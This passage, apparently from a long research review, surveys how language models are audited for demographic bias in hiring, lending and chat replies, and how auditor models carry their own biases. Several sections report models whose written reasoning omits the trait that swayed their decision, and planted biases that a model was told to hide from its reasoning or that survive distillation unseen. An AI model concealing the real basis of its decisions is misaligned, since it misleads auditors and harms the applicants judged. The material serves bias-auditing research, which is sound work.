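The preferences for fluent English, formal writing and Spanish were new. QwQ-32B favoured applicants who spoke Spanish for a job at Meta that did not require it. To check whether any second language would help, the researchers gave four other models 200 pairs each for Spanish, French, German and Mandarin. Spanish raised the acceptance rate by 3.5 to 5.0 points in every model, while French and German never raised it by more than 2. Mandarin had a large effect in only one model. This suggests that the models were responding to an association with an ethnic group rather than to language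 skills in general. But the evidence is weak because none of the effects was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The follow-up also left out QwQ-32B, the model with the original effect.

Biases found in one task did not always appear in another. Formal writing had no significant effect in hiring, and neither did Spanish in lending. Repeating the whole search can also change which biases it finds. In five runs of the lending task on Gemma 3 12B, the program found a gender bias every time, a preference for fluent English four times and a preference for ethnic minorities twice. Each bias had the same direction in every run that found it.

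The gaps in the table may be somewhat too large, because an effect that barely passes a strict test has often been inflated by chance. In another check, Arcuschin and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite the pairs for nine hiring traits three times and gave them all to Gemma 3 12B. Four of the traits, covering race, gender and Spanish, had been significant in the main study. Their gaps now averaged 1.6 points, compared with 2.0 for the five traits that had not been significant.

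Those five traits included having a professional email address and being willing to relocate. Race and gender affected this model's decisions no more than some ordinary résumé details did. An employer may have a good reason to prefer someone who will relocate, but would find it much harder to defend an equally large racial gap. Both count as decision shifts in the test, so the auditor has to judge which is unfair.

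### Biases that the stated reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An auditor who reads this reasoning can still miss bias, as one of the loan applications shows. The applicant was a 55-year-old janitor with an income of $156,564 who wanted to buy a motorcycle. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that the income was implausible for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When the application described him as African American, the model called the same income strong and approved the loan.

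Each explanation sounds reasonable on its own. Across 1,490 such pairs, the model approved the minority applicants 6.0 percentage points more often, but it cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the cases where its decision flipped. The applications are synthetic, and a highly paid janitor gives the model unusual room to argue for either decision, so the gap might be smaller on real applications.

Models differ in how openly they discuss such traits. In university admissions, Grok 4.1 Fast cited race in 67.5% of its answers to unedited applications, and GPT-4.1 in 6.0%. Grok sometimes counted an applicant's background in their favour because it would add diversity. Because of this openness, the program dropped 87% of the traits before testing them, and the table shows no biases for Grok in admissions. This is not evidence that Grok treated applicants equally.

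The filter also removes some of the largest effects. In one model, fluent English raised acceptance in hiring by 21.5 points, but the model cited it in 79% of its reasoning, so it did not count as a hidden bias. The filter removed a 20-point preference for local candidates for the same reason. An auditor who wants to know how a model treats people, whether or not its reasoning mentions why, should turn the filter off.

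Training a model to reason does not seem to make it disclose more of these biases. QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct share a base model, but only QwQ-32B was trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In lending, both models cited about 97% of the traits that significantly affected their decisions, and each had three hidden biases. However, Chua and Evans (2025) had earlier found that reasoning models acknowledged the influence of artificial hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for other models. A hint such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C" may be easier to notice and mention than a slight preference for one kind of applicant.

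The program uses GPT-5-mini to check whether a model has cited a trait. On 100 examples, its labels matched the consensus of two human annotators 84% of the time. In most of its errors, GPT-5-mini labeled a trait as cited when the model had not cited it, so the program probably discards some hidden biases.

### Comparing replies to different names

Most people use chatbots to write, learn or solve problems, so an audit of ordinary use can't just count approvals. OpenAI's 2024 study, by Eloundou and colleagues, was the first large fairness evaluation to use real chats. ChatGPT can remember a user's name, and at the time it had access to the name in about 15% of a user's chats. The researchers took 1.1 million opening messages from private chats and used GPT-4o to sort them into 66 tasks, such as debugging code or writing a story. These tasks covered about 30% of requests.

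The researchers then replayed the messages using 30 names to compare men and women, and 320 names to compare Asian, Black, Hispanic and white users. GPT-4o compared the replies in pairs and judged whether the difference amounted to a harmful stereotype.

At first, the researchers told GPT-4o which group had received which reply. It classified almost any difference as a harmful stereotype, and often did so again when they swapped the group labels. They therefore hid the groups and had GPT-4o judge which reply would be the stereotypical one for a woman or a man. They also showed it each pair in both orders to cancel out any effect of position.

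### Why the reverse stereotypes have to be subtracted

Because replies vary at random, even a model that ignores names will sometimes produce a stereotyped pair. For example, it might answer the ambiguous request for "ECE" projects with education projects half the time and engineering projects the other half, whoever asks.

| Reply to the woman | Reply to the man | Share of pairs | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
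| Education | Engineering | 25% | Stereotype |
| Engineering | Education | 25% | Reverse stereotype |
| Education | Education | 25% | Neither |
| Engineering | Engineering | 25% | Neither |

If the auditor counted only the stereotypes, this model would have a bias rate of 25%. Eloundou and colleagues subtract the reverse stereotypes:

net rate = forward rate − reverse rate = 25% − 25% = 0.

Now suppose the model suggests education projects to 60% of women and 40% of men. The forward rate is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, and the reverse rate is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. The net rate is 20%, which is exactly the difference between 60% and 40%. This works for any two shares. If w and m are the shares of women and men who get the education reply,

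w(1 − m) − m(1 − w) = w − m.

When the rater flags every pair of this kind, the net rate is therefore an ordinary group gap.

Eloundou and colleagues average the net rate over all the messages in a task, so opposite biases can cancel out. If a model stereotyped women on half of the story requests and did the reverse on the other half, its score could be zero. The researchers rarely saw net rates below zero, so cancellation probably had little effect on their results.

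### How often the replies followed stereotypes

On a random sample of chats, the net rate for gender was below about 0.1% of pairs. Open-ended tasks had the highest rates, probably because they give the model the most freedom. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the six models, scored above 2% when it wrote stories, while the other five stayed below 1% on every task. For GPT-4o mini, reverse stereotypes were only about a tenth as common as forward ones, so random variation accounted for little of what GPT-4o flagged.

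Rates were about twice as high when ChatGPT's memory feature supplied the name as when the name appeared in the user's custom instructions. An auditor who tests only custom instructions could therefore underestimate the bias.

Race produced lower rates than gender in every area except travel. The travel exception came largely from restaurant recommendations. For example, when asked for a restaurant in San Francisco, GPT-3.5 Turbo suggested Asian fusion to a user named Quynh and contemporary American food to one named Anne. GPT-4o also graded the replies on nine aspects of quality, including accuracy and clarity, and its scores did not differ significantly by gender or race.

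To check GPT-4o's ratings, the researchers recruited 454 people to judge about 50 pairs for each comparison. The table gives the correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and the average human rating, and how often the two agreed on the direction of the difference.

| Question | Correlation | Same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gender stereotype | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian–white stereotype | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black–white stereotype | 0.67 | 74% |
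| Hispanic–white stereotype | 0.34 | 42% |
| Which reply uses simpler language | 0.48 | 58% |
| Which reply uses more technical terms | 0.67 | 76% |

The agreement on gender is close, but even there GPT-4o could overrate a difference. One pair was two short biographies of a book lover, with "she" in the one for Kimberly and "he" in the one for James. On a scale from −1 to 1, GPT-4o rated the difference 0.94 and the human raters rated it 0.10. The correlations may also be higher than they would be for typical chats, because the researchers chose pairs across the full range of GPT-4o's ratings, and extreme cases are easier to agree on.

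The weaker agreement on race makes the low rates for race hard to interpret, since GPT-4o may have missed stereotypes that people would notice. Another model might do better. Llama 3.1 405B reached a correlation of 0.69 on the Hispanic–white pairs, twice GPT-4o's, although there were only 43 such pairs.

### Listing differences that nobody specified

A test for harmful stereotypes will miss other differences, such as longer answers for one group. OpenAI's study looked for these in four steps. First, GPT-4o read seven messages at a time, each with two replies, one to someone from each group. It described, in at most six words, any difference that occurred more than once. Next, it turned the descriptions into questions, such as "Which response uses simpler language?", and merged the duplicates. It then answered every question for every pair of replies. Finally, the researchers kept the questions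 whose answers differed significantly between the groups after a correction for multiple tests.

The differences between replies to women and men were too small for any single user to notice. On 100,000 random messages, GPT-4o picked the reply to the woman as the simpler one 52.1% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. It picked the reply to the man as the one with more context 51.4% of the time. In stories, women were slightly more likely to get a female main character (52.7%), and men were slightly more likely to get a darker tone (51.8%).

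The method cannot show whether anyone is worse off. Some people prefer a simpler answer, and GPT-4o's judgement of simplicity agreed only moderately with the human raters'. Eloundou and colleagues treat the list as a proof of concept. A sensible next step would be to have people judge a sample of pairs for each difference on the list.

The study also changes only the name, but real users differ in what they ask and how they write. If ChatGPT gave worse answers to people who wrote in a dialect, swapping Emily for Lakisha on the same message would not reveal it. Outsiders cannot repeat the study exactly because the messages are private, but OpenAI published the instructions needed to run the same kind of test on other messages.

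OpenAI still reports a version of this evaluation. Its 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, the safety document that accompanies the model, has a section on first-person fairness, OpenAI's term for fairness to the user. The GPT-5.6 card has one too. The first-person fairness evaluation is the only test in that card's chapter on bias, which is at most a page long.

OpenAI has also developed a test of political slant. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* explains that the test's categories of bias come from observed model behaviour. According to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025), OpenAI measured 30% less political bias in GPT-5 than in earlier models. Where bias remained, the model most often stated personal opinions, covered one side more fully or escalated the user's emotional language. The test measures bias between viewpoints, so the improvement may not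 extend to the treatment of women or ethnic minorities.

### Finding biases planted on purpose

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's biases, so nobody can calculate what share of them an audit finds. Researchers can instead plant a bias in a model and check whether the auditor detects it.

Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or reject loan applicants with a certain trait. In 40 tests, the instructions also told the model to hide this from its reasoning. The program found 34 of these biases (85%) and identified the direction of each correctly. It missed the other six because GPT-5-mini wrongly classified the model's reasoning as citing the trait. In 40 other tests, the instructions told the model to state its preference openly, and the program correctly left all of these out of its list of hidden biases.

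These tests were easier than a real audit in two ways. The researchers instructed the model always to approve or always to reject, a far stronger bias than a 3-point preference. They also took the planted traits from hypotheses their program had already proposed. The 85% therefore measures how well the program confirms a bias once it has the right hypothesis, not how often it would propose that hypothesis.

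*Distill to Detect* (Talaei, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task, in which the auditor does not know the subject of the bias. The researchers planted a preference for owls in one copy of a small Llama model and for the soft drink Fanta in another. They instructed a "teacher" model, for example, to always name the owl as its favourite animal, then trained a copy without the instruction to match the teacher's token probabilities on unrelated text. The preference passed to the copy although the training text never mentioned it, so reading that text would not have exposed it. The researchers chose a version of each copy that showed its preference when asked about animals or drinks but otherwise seemed normal.

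Two auditing agents, Petri and AuditBench Investigator, then questioned the models. Both agents are language models that choose their own questions and report what they find. In 30 sessions per model, Petri identified the preference for owls 37% of the time and the preference for Fanta 33% of the time. AuditBench Investigator identified them 13% and 17% of the time, respectively.

Talaei and colleagues raised these rates by amplifying the bias first. They attached about 4 million adjustable numbers to the original Llama model, which has 3 billion of its own, and trained only the new ones so that the combined model would imitate the suspect one on 5,000 ordinary requests. The add-on is too small to copy every difference between the original and suspect models, so it mainly picks up the strongest and most consistent one. The planted preference then starts to appear in answers to unrelated questions,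 where an agent can notice it.

| Planted preference | Auditor | Detected before amplification | Detected after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owls | Petri | 37% | 70% |
| Owls | AuditBench Investigator | 13% | 30% |
| Fanta | Petri | 33% | 100% |
| Fanta | AuditBench Investigator | 17% | 67% |

Larger add-ons worked less well. When the researchers retrained the whole model to imitate the suspect model, Petri found the preference for owls in only 17% of sessions. They think this is because a larger add-on also copies the many small changes that had kept the preference hidden.

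Repeating the questioning can only partly replace amplification. If each session has a 37% chance of finding the model's preference for owls, five independent sessions would find it at least once about 90% of the time. But the sessions may also report preferences the model does not have, and an auditor who does not know the answer cannot tell which reports are correct.

The amplification method requires the original model and the suspect model's token probabilities, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial chatbots. A preference for owls is also quite different from a group bias. An auditor would think of testing for race or gender bias long before a preference for owls, so group bias is easier to guess. But asking a model directly will often reveal a planted preference, whereas no single conversation can reveal a 3-point gap in loan approvals. To find such a gap, an agent would have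 to test its hypothesis on thousands of matched pairs.

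## Checking the auditor model for its own bias

Auditor models learned from the same kind of text as the models they audit, so they may have picked up the same associations. An auditor that rates one group's writing as more hostile than another's will report a gap even where none exists. The models in the earlier tests missed biased text about some groups more often than about others. A model may also label the same words differently depending on who seems to have written them, which is harder to notice.

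### How a name or a dialect changes the label

Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models for this problem in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*. The models, which included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, came from nine organisations and made about 4 million yes-or-no judgements.

For the experiment on names, Törnberg wrote 211 short self-introductions. In a typical one, the speaker enjoys quiet moments at home and likes routine. Each pair of texts differed only in the speaker's name, which was white in one and Arab, Asian, Black or Hispanic in the other. The models answered 39 questions about the speaker, such as whether the speaker was intelligent, lazy or hireable. The table gives some of the average gaps between minority and white names, in percentage points.

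| Names | More often rated | Less often rated | Significant results, out of 741 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arab | Hireable 7.6; intelligent 3.8; emotional 1.9 | Compliant 3.0; self-disciplined 2.6; angry 2.4 | 37 |
| Asian | Intelligent 4.3; hireable 3.0; creative 2.6 | Sociable 4.0; confident 3.6; a leader 3.2 | 31 |
| Black | Hireable 3.1; gossipy 1.9; aggressive 1.2 | Self-disciplined 6.0; warm 2.3; ambitious 1.9 | 30 |
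| Hispanic | Intelligent 3.6; analytical 3.5; poor 2.2 | Self-disciplined 2.8; good communicators 2.8; from a STEM background 2.7 | 18 |

These gaps are small, and only 116 of the 2,964 combinations of model, question and group (4%) were significant after a correction for multiple tests. For example, 18 of the 19 models rated people with Black names as more aggressive, but the gap was significant in only one. So much agreement is unlikely to be chance. However, all the models read the same names and sentences, so any oddity in the materials could shift their ratings in the same direction. The list of Arab names includes Rajesh and Arlene, and the list of Black names includes Bessie and Mable, which may suggest an older person. The introductions also say almost nothing about the traits being rated, and a name would probably matter less in a text with more evidence.

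All 19 models rated people with Arab and Black names as more hireable than people with white names, and 17 did the same for Asian names. This is the reverse of the pattern found among human employers. Hispanic names had no consistent effect. Like Arcuschin and colleagues, Törnberg suspects that post-training overcorrected for bias, in this case the kind of racial bias that outsiders test for most often, but has no direct evidence of this.

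Dialect had much larger effects. Törnberg wrote 15 introductions and 20 confrontational messages in standard American English, then rewrote them in African American English with features such as "ain't" and the habitual "be". The models answered 16 questions about the texts.

| Judgement | African American English minus standard English, in points | Models with a gap in this direction |
|---|---|---|
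| Professional tone | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | −18 | 16 of 19 |
| Angry | +15 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +9 | 18 of 19 |

Here 121 of 304 results (40%) were significant. Llama 4 Maverick had some of the largest gaps. In 22% of its answers about the dialect texts, it described the speaker as having been in prison, compared with none of its answers about the standard texts. Anyone who audited these models using only names would have concluded that they favour Black applicants.

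The gap in professional tone may partly reflect formality, since many readers would call any text with "ain't" informal. Törnberg replies that nothing in linguistics justifies the penalty. The toxicity gap is harder to defend, because both versions make the same complaint. But the estimate comes from only 20 constructed pairs, so the size of the gap in natural writing is uncertain.

### How an auditor invents a gap

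Suppose two groups have each written 10,000 texts, and 5% of each group's texts are toxic. The auditor flags 90% of each group's toxic texts, but it also flags 5% of group A's harmless texts and 14% of group B's. That difference is as large as Törnberg's average toxicity gap.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic texts flagged, out of 500 | 450 | 450 |
| Harmless texts flagged, out of 9,500 | 475 | 1,330 |
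| Total flagged | 925 | 1,780 |
| Toxicity the auditor reports | 9.3% | 17.8% |

The auditor reports nearly twice as much toxicity in group B, although the true rates are identical. Because 95% of the texts are harmless, almost the whole 9-point difference in false positive rates carries over into the reported toxicity rates. Auditing a million texts instead of 10,000 would reduce the random error but not this bias.

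*Who Gets Counted?* (2026) explains that mistakes about which group a text belongs to usually make the gap between groups look smaller. If two groups are equally large and a model puts a tenth of each group's texts in the other group, true rates of 12% and 8% become 11.6% and 8.4%. With more than two groups, the errors can widen or narrow a gap. A model can also distort the comparison by refusing texts from one group more often, so auditors should count refusals separately for each group.

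### Labels from members of the affected groups

The most direct check is to have people label a sample of each group's texts, then measure the auditor's error rates for each group. Corpus classifiers need the same check. Overall accuracy can hide bias, as in the example, where the auditor labels about 90% of texts correctly. Measuring each group's false positive rate to within 2 points would take about 1,160 harmless texts from group B and about 460 from group A.

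The choice of annotators matters too. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, collected labels for 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Black, Jewish and LGBTQ+ people. Half the labels on each post came from members of the group it concerned. Ten existing models agreed with the members' labels 59% to 70% of the time. That is poor, because about 40% of the posts were toxic, so a program that called every post harmless would agree about 60% of the time.

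An auditor who tries to save money by prompting a model to answer as a member of the group may get less accurate answers. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, tested this kind of prompt on tweets that people had labelled as sexist or not. With a demographic persona, GPT-4o's accuracy on English tweets went from 76% to 75%, and Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on Spanish tweets fell from 64% to 58%.

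### Swapping the cue in the auditor's own input

Auditors can also test the auditor model with matched pairs, such as the same text in two dialects. Any consistent difference in its labels comes from the auditor model, and nobody has to decide which label is correct.

This check covers only the cues someone thinks to swap. Swapping a dialect also takes a fluent writer, because a clumsy rewrite can change the tone. If the check reveals a bias, hiding the cue may help, which is why OpenAI's researchers hid the groups from GPT-4o in their study of names. A program can mask a name before the auditor reads a text, but masking a dialect requires rewriting the text.

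### Planted cases

A third option is to test the auditor on planted biases, which must not be detectable from superficial clues. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes medical models with planted biases, one of them racial. If only the biased answers had involved a patient's ethnicity, an auditor could have found those answers by looking for any mention of ethnicity. The researchers therefore added random ethnicities to the control questions. They also matched the accuracy of the biased and control answers so that an auditor couldn't find the bias by looking for wrong answers.

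A test of an auditor model also needs cases with no bias, because otherwise a model that flags everything gets a perfect score. Liu and Chu (2025), in *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?*, tested 12 models on biased scenarios only. On average, the models missed between 3% and 33% of them. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters missed 4%, while one with 14 billion missed 11%. These results can't show whether the small model is the better judge or calls almost everything biased.

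People should also check that the planted cases contain the intended bias. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), two models rewrote answers to add features that can mislead a judge, such as an overconfident tone. Human experts found that the rewriting had worked in 95% of one model's cases and 87% of the other's. If 13% of the planted cases contain no bias, an auditor that makes no mistakes will still appear to miss 13% of them.

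### Auditors from different model families

Using several auditors helps if they make different mistakes, but language models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The errors of 20 models that rated résumés were also strongly correlated.

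Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much independent information a panel provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives

effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Human annotators provided 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes by the same measure. Using more advanced models may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that errors stayed correlated when each company's more advanced model did the judging.

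These studies did not measure group bias, but a majority vote cannot remove a bias that most of the models share. Since 18 of Törnberg's 19 models rated the dialect as more toxic, a panel of them would probably do the same.

A second model might do better if it could read the first one's reasoning. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Chain-of-Models*, but on four cognitive biases, not on group bias. They gave Qwen2.5-72B factual questions with a misleading cue, such as a claim that most people had chosen option B. A model from another family then read Qwen's reasoning and gave the final answer. The table shows the share of correct answers.

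| Misleading cue | Qwen alone | Then GPT-4o | Then GLM-5 | Then Kimi-K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people chose this | 83.0% | 88.7% | 57.5% | 40.0% |
| Experts recommend this | 66.5% | 82.8% | 71.5% | 50.0% |
| An irrelevant remark | 95.5% | 94.0% | 93.0% | 80.5% |
| The user prefers this | 65.5% | 64.0% | 89.0% | 71.5% |

Accuracy rose in only 7 of 20 combinations of auditor and cue, counting two further auditors, DeepSeek-V3 and MiniMax-M2.5. Each figure is based on 200 answers, so differences of a few points could be chance, but a fall from 83% to 40% could not. Kimi-K2.5 resisted three of the four cues best when it answered alone, yet it was the worst auditor for two of them. A model's own resistance to a bias is therefore a poor guide to how well it will correct another model.

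Choosing the best auditor for each cue raised accuracy on separate test questions from 80.5% with Qwen alone to 88.4%. But this required knowing which cue was present. Group bias would also be harder to catch this way, because it seldom shows in a single decision.

### Correcting the measured rates

If auditors know the error rates, they can correct each group's count with the formula already used to estimate how much of a corpus is biased. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) calls it the Rogan-Gladen estimator and writes it as

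corrected rate = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR),

where FPR is the false positive rate and TPR is the share of toxic texts that the auditor catches. For group A in the example, this gives (9.25 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 5%. For group B, it gives (17.8 − 14) / (90 − 14), also 5%, so the invented gap disappears.

The correction works only if the auditor team uses each group's own error rates, rather than saving effort by using the average false positive rate, 9.5%, for both groups.

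| | Group A | Group B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Auditor's count | 9.3% | 17.8% | 8.5 |
| Corrected with each group's own rates | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Corrected with the average rate | −0.3% | 10.3% | 10.6 |

The shared rate makes the false gap larger than it was without correction. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem when one model graded two others. On biology questions, a shared correction ranked the wrong model first with high confidence. The error grows as TPR − FPR shrinks, so it is worst for weak auditors. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) also shared rates, applying those measured on AI-written reviews to comparisons between human reviewers, and called the assumption plausible but untested.

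The number of human labels also limits how precise the corrected rates can be. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for this uncertainty. If people label 500 harmless and 100 toxic texts from each group in the example, the corrected gap is zero, plus or minus 4.4 points, however many texts the auditor reads. With 5,000 harmless texts per group, the margin falls to about 1.5 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false positive rates, so any extra labelling should go mainly into harmless texts.

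### Why human labels are no neutral standard

Lee and colleagues treat human labels as the truth, so their correction brings the auditor's count closer to what the annotators would have reported, even if the annotators are biased. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews evidence of such bias. Sap and colleagues (2019) found that annotators were significantly less likely to label a tweet offensive when told its likely dialect. In a later study, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

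If the annotators and the auditor both wrongly flag text in a dialect, comparing their labels will show no error. Rewriting the text in another dialect and checking whether the auditor's label changes would still expose the problem, so it is worth running both checks.

Members of a group and outsiders also disagreed on 27.5% of posts in the data from Suvarna and colleagues. Outsiders usually saw more harm than members did, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people. For posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that members saw. The choice of annotators could therefore change which group seems to face the most abuse.

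Members of the same group also apply different standards. Mohammadi and colleagues estimated that Black annotators had 5.5 times the odds of white annotators of calling a tweet sexist, while Latino annotators had 0.46 times the odds of white annotators. Annotators living in Africa had 0.06 times the odds of those in Europe. If these estimates are combined, a Black annotator in Africa would have about a third of the odds of a white annotator in Europe. Men and women did not differ significantly. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) also describes differing attitudes within communities towards reclaimed slurs.

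These differences matter less for clear cases. The tweets accounted for about 92% of the variation in the sexism labels, and the remaining 8% included random error as well as the annotators' backgrounds. But *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that sharp divisions in toxicity labels were linked to annotators' ethnicity in all but one of the datasets it examined.

Models do not consistently agree more with one group of annotators. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found that they agreed slightly more with majority groups in some datasets and slightly more with minority groups in others. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) found mostly similar error rates across annotator groups, but in one dataset the model disagreed with 38% of Black annotators' labels and 23% to 30% of other groups'. An auditor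 can check whether such disagreements matter by calculating the group gap separately with each annotator group's labels. If the gap's direction stays the same, the conclusion does not depend on which group's labels are used.

### Whether models should audit models

The case against model auditors is that models share too many errors. An auditor with the same bias as the target model will tend to miss it, and a second auditor may well miss it too. Human labels can correct this, but needing them may reduce the benefit of using a model. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

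The main argument for using an auditor model, even though it may be biased, is that people can't read this much text and would have their own biases. A model's errors are at least easy to measure, because anyone can run it on thousands of test texts.

Simpler tools can also be less accurate than language models. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) compared ways of inferring American voters' race in order to estimate racial gaps. The standard statistical tool understated the gaps, and its usual correction overstated them. For outcomes linked to where people live, the language models' estimates were the most accurate.

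The reply is convincing for a corpus audit if people have measured the auditor's error rates for each group and the gap between groups is larger than the remaining uncertainty. It is much weaker for comparisons between dialects, where the auditor's own bias may be larger than the gap being measured. For decisions such as loan approvals, people can avoid the problem by using a program to count the approvals instead of having a model judge the results.

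## Hiring, lending and medical decisions

In audits of hiring decisions, GPT-3.5 and several résumé-ranking models favoured white applicants, while most chatbots released since 2024 slightly favour Black and female applicants or show no gap. All ten models in the main test of age disfavoured older applicants. Results in medicine are mixed, and some of the largest effects involve income, sexual orientation or sex rather than race. Much of this evidence concerns models from 2023 to 2025. The newest models tested are the five that Vohra and Ravikiran audited in September 2026.

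### Ranking résumés by similarity

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so a program can measure how similar two texts are in meaning. Hiring software can use one to find the résumés closest to a job description, without prompting a model for a decision. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three such models, all built on the small language model Mistral 7B. They put 120 first names on 554 résumés, compared the résumés with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and checked whether each group made up its fair share of the closest matches.

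White-associated names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests, and women's names in only 11.1%. Black men's names did worst, and in some comparisons the other group had the advantage every time.

The 85.1% is a share of tests and doesn't measure the size of the gap between groups. The tests drew on more than three million comparisons, so even a small advantage could count as statistically significant. The result also depends on how common the names are. In one set, Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that appeared about 5.5 times as often in a large web corpus as the Black names, to match the two groups' shares of the American population. When they matched the names differently, the group favoured in most tests could change. Shortening the résumés, which makes the name a larger part of the text, produced up to 22.2% more biased results.

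### Interview decisions by chatbots

Gao and colleagues gave chatbots one application at a time and had them answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer the applicant a phone interview. They used real postings for entry-level jobs and names from field experiments on human employers. The table shows nine of their 14 models, with the group each one favoured and the gap in percentage points.

| Model | Released | Race | Gender |
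|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | White 2.1 | Men 1.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | None detected | Women 5.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | Black 0.6 | Women 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | Black 3.0 | Women 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | Black 1.0 | Women 2.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | August 2025 | None detected | Women 0.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | Black 1.0 | Women 0.6 |
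| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | None detected | None detected |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | Black 1.6 | Women 0.7 |

GPT-3.5's racial gap was slightly larger than the 1.6 points that Kline and colleagues (2022) found among human recruiters at 108 large American companies. No later model significantly favoured white or male applicants. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations, which fits the table, but GPT-3.5 is the only model in the older generation. It was also unusually lenient, approving 91% of applications.

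They also report that models favouring Black names tend to favour women, and suggest that one post-training process causes both. Their figures hardly support this. Across the 13 models tested for both, the correlation between the race and gender gaps is about 0.3, and it disappears when GPT-3.5 is left out.

Karvonen and Marks, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found much larger gaps in the same direction. They used real résumés from information technology and included an instruction against bias in every prompt. In the simple version of the test, Mistral Small favoured Black candidates by 2 points. When they added Meta's name, location and description of its culture, the gap grew to 11 points. The same details produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

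To test whether the praise of diversity in Meta's description explained the preference, Karvonen and Marks removed every such phrase. The gaps stayed about the same. The gap disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision on 63 résumés when they changed the candidate's group, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. The prompts lacked the detailed job descriptions that a recruiter would normally use.

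Vohra and Ravikiran found no such gap in the newer models they tested, which included GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models shortlisted 56% of applicants, and shortlisted Black applicants 0.2 percentage points less often than white ones, with a 95% interval from 0.5 points less to 0.2 points more. When the models rated applicants on a five-point scale, those with Black names scored 0.047 points higher, a difference that was not significant after correction for multiple tests. However, these prompts were minimal, and Karvonen and Marks found that simple prompts can hide a gap. The two studies don't show whether realistic company details would bring the gap back in the 2026 models.

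### Salary estimates favour men

A model may invite more women than men to interviews and still suggest paying women less. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. Five older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, estimated a salary for every version in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior one. The average estimate was higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

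The versions differed in adjectives as well as names, with words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women, because people often describe men and women in these terms. To separate the effects, the researchers changed only the name, title and pronouns in 300 résumés. Three of four models still estimated more for the man in the ordinary recruiter role, but only one did in the senior role. Where the effect of these changes was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the full gap, and the adjectives accounted for the rest.

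If men and women describe themselves differently, an audit that swaps only names would therefore miss part of the gap that real applicants might face. But the researchers used wording that a language model had generated and did not check it with human readers, so men's and women's real résumés may differ less.

The results for race were less consistent. They are also harder to interpret, because four models asked to identify the applicant's group recognised only 8% of the white versions as white and mostly answered that they could not tell.

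### Why the hiring studies disagree

The table compares the results. One of the studies it includes, *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026), had ten open models choose repeatedly between two candidates for the same job.

| Study | Models | Task | Race favoured | Gender favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | 3 embedding models | Match résumés to jobs | White, in 85.1% of tests | Women in only 11.1% of tests |
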